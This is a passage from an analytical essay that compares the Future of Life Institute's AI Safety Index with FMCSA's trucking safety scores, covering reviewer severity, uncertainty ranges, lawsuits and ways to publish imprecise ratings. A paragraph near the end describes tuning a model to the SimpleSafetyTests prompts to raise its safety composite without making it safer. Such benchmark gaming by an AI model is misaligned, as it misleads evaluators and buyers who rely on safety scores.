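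If five reviewers grade each of the nine companies in each of the six domains, there are 270 grades. The model has at most 34 parameters: nine for companies, six for domains, seven for reviewers and 12 for the steps between F and A+. That is about eight grades per parameter, twice as many as in the indicator model.

A simplified example shows what the institute could learn. Reviewer P grades only governance, and R grades only existential safety, while Q grades both.

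| Reviewer | Average grade, governance | Average grade, existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | – |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| R | – | 0.2 |
| Mean | 1.25 | 0.45 |

The companies score 0.8 points lower on existential safety, but Q, who graded both domains, scored them only 0.3 points lower. The other 0.5 points arise because R is stricter than P. This calculation requires a reviewer who graded both domains, and the institute hasn't published which reviewers graded which domains.

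Correcting for reviewers' severity would probably change the order of companies very little. It would help more when comparing domains, or editions with different reviewers. The model could also reveal a reviewer who is unusually harsh towards one company, but not a mistake that the whole panel shares.

Researchers would need each grade labelled by reviewer, such as "Reviewer 3". Readers might guess which reviewer gave which grades, because there are only seven reviewers and their specialities are public. The institute could instead fit the model itself and publish the results without the individual grades.

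It could also publish a range of plausible ranks for each company. The next table shows estimates of where a much larger panel with the same evidence would rank each company, using the earlier assumptions of five independent reviewers per domain and a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Each range excludes ranks that the company has less than a 5% chance of matching or beating, and ranks where it has less than a 5% chance of placing that low or lower.

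| Company | Published rank | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2–3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5–7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 5–7 |
| xAI | 7 | 6–8 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 7–9 |
| Mistral | 9 | 8–9 |

Some makers of capability scores already report the uncertainty in their estimates. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, gives 90% intervals for its results and does not rank its tasks by difficulty because the estimates are too uncertain. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the capability of 782 models and reports standard errors from 0.03 to 3.3, which show that some estimates are about a hundred times as precise as others.

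Even good intervals would describe only the companies in the table. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers with very few independent models treat their comparisons as descriptions of those models. The same caution seems right for nine developers, whose grades can't establish, for instance, that companies with bug bounties are generally safer.

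### What the indicators have in common

The Index appears to have a strong common factor, though that factor is not necessarily safety. When the published domain letter grades are converted to numbers and the domains are put on the same scale, one principal component accounts for about 88% of the variation between the nine companies, compared with the 47% that a single factor explained across the eight safety benchmarks.

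The common factor in companies' grades may be safety, since careful companies may do well in every domain. But the grades would look much the same if the factor were openness, because reviewers depend on what companies publish, or if reviewers formed a general opinion of each company and applied it in every domain. IRT could estimate the common factor more precisely in each case, but it could not show which explanation is true.

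Current Harms, the domain that relies most on benchmarks and reported incidents, correlates at only 0.60 to 0.79 with the other five domains, while those five all correlate at 0.85 or higher with each other. This fits the idea that the common factor partly reflects how much companies disclose, but nine companies are too few to settle the question.

The same limit applies to AI models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that their short tests can reproduce a benchmark but don't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

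Why a common factor exists also matters when a new danger appears. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations for the single factor that dominates capability benchmarks. Models may have one deep ability that improves all their results, or developers may be working on many unrelated skills at the same time. Both would produce nearly the same scores. If the first explanation holds for safety, a model with a high θ should also handle a danger that nobody has tested, but if the second holds, its developer may only have trained it on every danger on the current list.

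## What happens when scores are published and used

FMCSA developed its first scoring system, SafeStat, to help it choose which carriers to inspect. In 1999 it put the results online, and shippers, insurers and safety campaigners began using them for their own decisions, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Alliance for Safe, Efficient and Competitive Truck Transportation v. FMCSA* (D.C. Circuit, 2014). FMCSA replaced SafeStat with the SMS in 2010 and published the SMS percentiles too, except those for crashes and hazardous materials.

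Insurance specialists told the National Academies panel that the percentiles gave insurers, shippers and brokers (who match freight with carriers) a common way to describe risk. The percentiles helped insurers decide what coverage to offer and how much to charge. They also mattered in court, because people injured in a crash could sue a shipper or broker for choosing the carrier carelessly. A brokers' representative complained that FMCSA's disclaimer about the scores confused everyone and that state courts interpreted it differently.

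Lockridge was only partly right to say in 2018 that the Department of Transportation had never intended brokers, insurers and lawyers to use the scores like this. When FMCSA announced the SMS in 2010, it promised shippers regular assessments of carriers' safety. In 2012 the agency posted slides encouraging the public to use the scores in business decisions, alongside official safety ratings and insurance records.

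### The lawsuits and the 2015 law

Three trade associations sued shortly before the SMS started, arguing that FMCSA was introducing a new test of carriers' fitness without giving them a proper chance to comment. They settled in 2011 in exchange for the disclaimer. A group of trucking companies, brokers and associations sued again over the 2012 slides. The D.C. Circuit dismissed that case in June 2014 because the slides only explained a system that FMCSA had announced in 2010, and the 60-day deadline for challenging it had long passed.

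The judges therefore did not decide whether the scoring method was sound. The losing side said the ruling left brokers and shippers unsure how to use the scores when choosing carriers, according to CCJ's *Lawsuit against CSA, lack of rulemaking on scoring dismissed*.

The industry had more success in Congress. The Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act of December 2015 stopped FMCSA from publishing percentiles and alerts for property carriers. Those for passenger carriers stayed public, and the police could still see everything. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that FMCSA at first took down more than the law required while it changed its website.

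The law left the measures behind the percentiles public, so anyone can still look up a carrier's equivalent of the 9.35 in the earlier worked example. That number means little without other carriers' results. A data company could probably collect enough measures to build its own ranking, so the law made comparisons harder without preventing them.

The Supreme Court's May 2026 decision in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* gave freight brokers a new reason to look for safety data. A man injured in a truck crash had sued the broker C.H. Robinson for hiring the carrier. He argued that the carrier's "Conditional" federal safety rating should have warned the broker, according to *SCOTUS Paves the Way for Freight Broker Liability*, a summary by the law firm Cozen O'Connor. The justices unanimously allowed such claims under state law but did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been careless.

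FMCSA lets carriers with a Conditional rating keep operating, so a court could now hold a broker liable for hiring a carrier that the government allows on the road. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in *Supreme Court Rules Freight Brokers Face State Negligent Hiring Claims*, advised brokers to review carriers' SMS scores and BASIC percentiles. A broker would presumably have to ask a freight carrier for its percentiles, and a carrier with bad ones has little reason to share them.

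### Declaring carriers unfit

The official safety rating is separate from the SMS. Investigators examine up to six factors: five groups of rules and the carrier's crash rate. A very serious violation, or a pattern of lesser ones, adds a point to a factor, and a pattern of breaking the limits on driving hours adds two. One point makes a factor conditional and two make it unsatisfactory. A carrier with two unsatisfactory factors, or one unsatisfactory factor and at least three conditional ones, fails overall. FMCSA can then order it to stop operating.

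Few carriers ever go through such a review. In the 2019 fiscal year, investigators carried out 11,671 reviews, and FMCSA issued 2,701 Satisfactory, 1,842 Conditional and 306 Unsatisfactory ratings, according to the agency's request for comments, *Safety Fitness Determinations* (Federal Register, 2023). That is fewer than one rating per 100 active carriers. A Satisfactory rating lasts until the next rated review, however long that takes. Even the Truckload Carriers Association calls the ratings stale in *FMCSA Modernization Reform* (2026), and points out that the agency has much more recent inspection data.

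FMCSA proposed using that data in January 2016. The proposal would have declared carriers unfit based on roadside records, an investigation or both, and replaced the three ratings with a single label, "Unfit". Safety groups and state police mostly supported the plan, while many carriers and some trade associations opposed it.

GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2015), testimony to Congress from the year before, explains why the plan was risky. GAO had asked FMCSA to revise the SMS to account for sparse data, but FMCSA refused because it thought the scores were good enough for setting priorities. The scores may have been good enough for that, but closing a company requires much stronger evidence than sending it a letter does.

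Suppose FMCSA declared a carrier unfit whenever at least 40% of its inspections found a violation. A carrier whose trucks would fail only 20% of all possible inspections should pass. It would have a 3% chance of being wrongly declared unfit after 20 inspections, but a 26% chance after five.

The FAST Act also barred FMCSA from using percentiles or alerts to decide whether a carrier is fit until the Transportation Department's inspector general certified several improvements. FMCSA replied that its proposal used neither, because it compared each carrier's absolute measure with a fixed failure standard. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that an industry coalition urged the government in February 2017 to repair the scoring programme first. FMCSA withdrew the proposal that year to wait for the National Academies study.

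FMCSA reopened the question in August 2023 and received 184 comments. It missed a May target for publishing a new proposal and, as of July 2026, planned to publish one by the end of November, according to Overdrive's *Broker transparency, AEBs, EPA emissions* (2026). The proposal would then have to go through public comment before it could become a rule.

### Relative and absolute standards

The 2016 proposal would have given carriers a target that didn't change when their competitors improved. Cullen (2016), in *FMCSA*, quoted the agency's head of enforcement, Joe DeLorenzo, as saying that carriers would always know what that target was.

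If five carriers with violation measures of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 all halve their violations, their percentiles stay at 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0, so the first two still exceed a threshold of 65. With a fixed limit of 7, the first two would fail before the improvement and none would fail after it.

But a fixed limit is more vulnerable to changes in measurement. If inspectors started recording twice as many violations for the same driving, the original measures would double and four of the five carriers would fail, while the percentiles wouldn't change.

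An absolute standard also needs a reason for being set where it is. A limit of 7 makes sense if carriers above it crash unacceptably often, which FMCSA can check. The AI Safety Index grades companies against written standards, but there is no comparable evidence of how much more harm to expect from a company with a C than from one with a B. Its standards therefore describe what the institute and its reviewers consider good practice, which is useful but different in kind from a maximum crash rate.

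Readers often see these absolute grades presented as a ranking. Axios reported both Anthropic's rank and its grade, but for Meta it reported only that the company rose two places. Meta would have risen at least one place even if its grade had not changed, because xAI fell below it.

### How companies respond

The best response to a bad score is to become safer. Carriers can also contest violations through the state reviews described earlier, escape their record, or improve only what the scorers count.

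Some carriers escape their record by registering again under another name. GAO calls those that do this to evade enforcement "chameleon" carriers. A newly registered company has no inspections and no percentile, so it can look better than an honest competitor with one bad year. In 2012, GAO found that FMCSA screened new applicants for this only if they carried passengers or household goods. GAO recommended using data to screen freight companies as well, and FMCSA agreed.

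Carriers must already disclose common ownership with other registered companies. A highway bill in the House of Representatives would extend this duty to brokers and freight forwarders, according to Overdrive's *Parking, predatory truck leasing, ELD certification*. FMCSA could also use these disclosures in scoring, by attaching an old company's record to its successor.

Other companies study the formula. While FMCSA was still developing its item response theory model, SambaSafety's customers could use the company's own version to see how they might score. According to Lockridge, Steve Bryan of SambaSafety advised that violations spread over many areas would hurt a carrier much more than the same trouble in one area. A carrier could use that advice to fix its management, or just to decide which kinds of violation to eliminate first. The National Academies panel wanted carriers to be able to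 calculate their own scores so they could try to improve them, which makes sense only if improving the score usually makes the carrier safer.

The record for AI companies is shorter. Mistral, which came last in the latest AI Safety Index, disputed its result, telling Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can adapt the models and add their own safety controls. That objection is reasonable for indicators about a finished product, but it explains much less about Mistral's F for governance. Z.ai and DeepSeek also release model weights but scored higher.

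Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. His evidence was that more than half of them had answered it, when at first there had been little or no interest. Tegmark has a stake in the claim, and answering a survey doesn't show that a company has changed its safety practices. The four highest-ranked companies had all retreated from their pledges to pause. Perhaps they would have retreated further without the Index, but there is no way to tell from the grades.

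Answering the survey can raise a company's score directly. If reviewers weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally, going from an F to an A on the survey indicator would add 4 ÷ 60 = 0.07 points to the overall score. Alibaba Cloud didn't answer the survey and finished 0.01 points behind Z.ai, which did, so Alibaba Cloud might have taken fifth place by answering.

Companies may also get advice from the organizations that grade them, as G42 did from SaferAI. The advice may have made G42 safer, or it may have brought the company's safety framework closer to SaferAI's checklist.

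Developers could tune a model to a benchmark more cheaply than carriers can change a fleet to improve its score. GLM 5.1 scored 0.81 on the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests. Training it to pass them all could add 0.04 to its HELM Safety composite without making it safer on any other request. The low score suggests that Z.ai hasn't done this, but a reader couldn't tell from a rival's high score whether the rival had.

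### Whether to publish an imprecise score

The main argument for publishing scores is that companies care about their reputations. A carrier with bad public percentiles may lose customers or pay more for insurance, which gives it a reason to improve before FMCSA intervenes. John Lannen of the Truck Safety Coalition told the National Academies panel that the programme had improved the industry's safety culture, and worried that hiding the results would deprive shippers and the public of useful comparisons.

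Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, readers can see the suspicious BBQ results for Gemini and Mistral because the Future of Life Institute published the test scores as well as the final grades.

Buyers will still compare companies if a score disappears, but they may rely on price, reputation or a private rating whose method outsiders can't check. A rough score can be better than these alternatives if people know how rough it is.

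However, the panel thought that the SMS almost certainly flagged some safe carriers and missed some unsafe ones, especially among small companies. FMCSA wastes only a letter or a visit on a wrong alert, but a small carrier could lose its main customer. William Voss, another witness, argued that public percentiles might make carriers less willing to share safety techniques. A company has a reason to keep a good idea to itself if a rival's improvement worsens its own percentile.

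A missing alert can also mislead buyers, because for a small carrier it often means only that FMCSA has too little data. Based on FMCSA's 2015 figures, a broker who refused every carrier with an alert would have rejected about half of the largest companies and accepted many small ones about which almost nothing was known, possibly including chameleon carriers.

The panel couldn't decide whether FMCSA should publish the percentiles. It wanted the agency to study the percentiles' error rates, and said a decision would require an experiment with randomised or controlled release. For instance, FMCSA could publish percentiles for a random half of carriers and later compare the two halves' crashes. The FAST Act created a much weaker version of this experiment in 2015, when it removed only freight carriers' percentiles from public view. Researchers could compare crash trends for freight and passenger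 carriers before and after the change, but the industries differ in so many other ways that the result would be hard to interpret.

Nine AI developers are too few for a randomised experiment. Researchers could randomise the readers instead, by giving some buyers a plain ranking and others the same results with error ranges, then asking both groups to choose a supplier. This would show whether error ranges stop buyers from relying on tiny gaps between scores, but not whether publishing scores makes companies safer.

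Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute, which publishes safety grades for AI developers, has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. These reviewers may be well qualified to judge safety plans, but readers who disagree with them have reason to want the evidence behind each grade.

### Safer ways to report a score

Hospital ratings show how to publish uncertain results. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, adjusts hospitals' outcomes for how ill patients were on admission, according to the National Academies. It then sorts hospitals into three groups by whether their outcomes are higher than expected, lower than expected or no different. It also publishes an error range for each hospital, so readers can see when two hospitals' ranges overlap.

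Under the earlier assumptions about the AI Safety Index's reviewers, each company's score would have a 95% margin of about 0.25 points either way. The nine companies average 1.27, so a similar method would roughly split them into three groups, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above average, Meta indistinguishable from average, and the other five below.

These bands avoid a false ranking between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but they also hide the larger gap between Z.ai and Mistral, which is probably real. They are also relative to the average, so a developer rated "above average" could still be unsafe. Publishing the error ranges next to the absolute grades would avoid both problems, although bands work better for readers who will look at only one word.

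Medicare calculates a hospital's result from as few as one case but publishes it only if there are at least 25. FMCSA could likewise keep using three bad inspections as a reason to look at a small trucking carrier, but publish a comparison only when it has more data. A higher threshold for publication makes sense because a shipper reading a website usually can't check a weak lead the way an investigator can.

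A result of "insufficient data" should also look different from a pass. Under FMCSA's 2016 plan, a carrier that passed a review would have looked the same as one that nobody had reviewed. A draft amendment from the House Transportation Committee (2026) would have FMCSA describe each carrier with one of two sentences until a new fitness rule takes effect, stating either that the carrier meets all operating requirements or that it doesn't. This might suit a broker who wants something simple to show a court, but a company with ten years of good inspections could get the same sentence as one that registered last month.

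Showing separate results for each domain helps readers with different priorities. The AI Safety Index already does this, and Axios used the domain grades to report that existential safety was the industry's weakest area. In trucking, an independent review team recommended in 2014 that FMCSA also mark which information reliably relates to crashes and which may be useful for other reasons. Unsafe Driving, unlike Driver Fitness, would probably be marked as reliably related to crashes.

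An improved entry for xAI in the AI Safety Index might give its score as 0.65, with a range of 0.40 to 0.90 and a plausible rank of sixth to eighth. It could add that reviewers based the F in Current Harms largely on reports of sexual images made with Grok, and that xAI hadn't answered the survey. It could also state how much evidence the reviewers had when they gave xAI an F in governance. A buyer would learn more from these few lines than from a rank of seventh alone.
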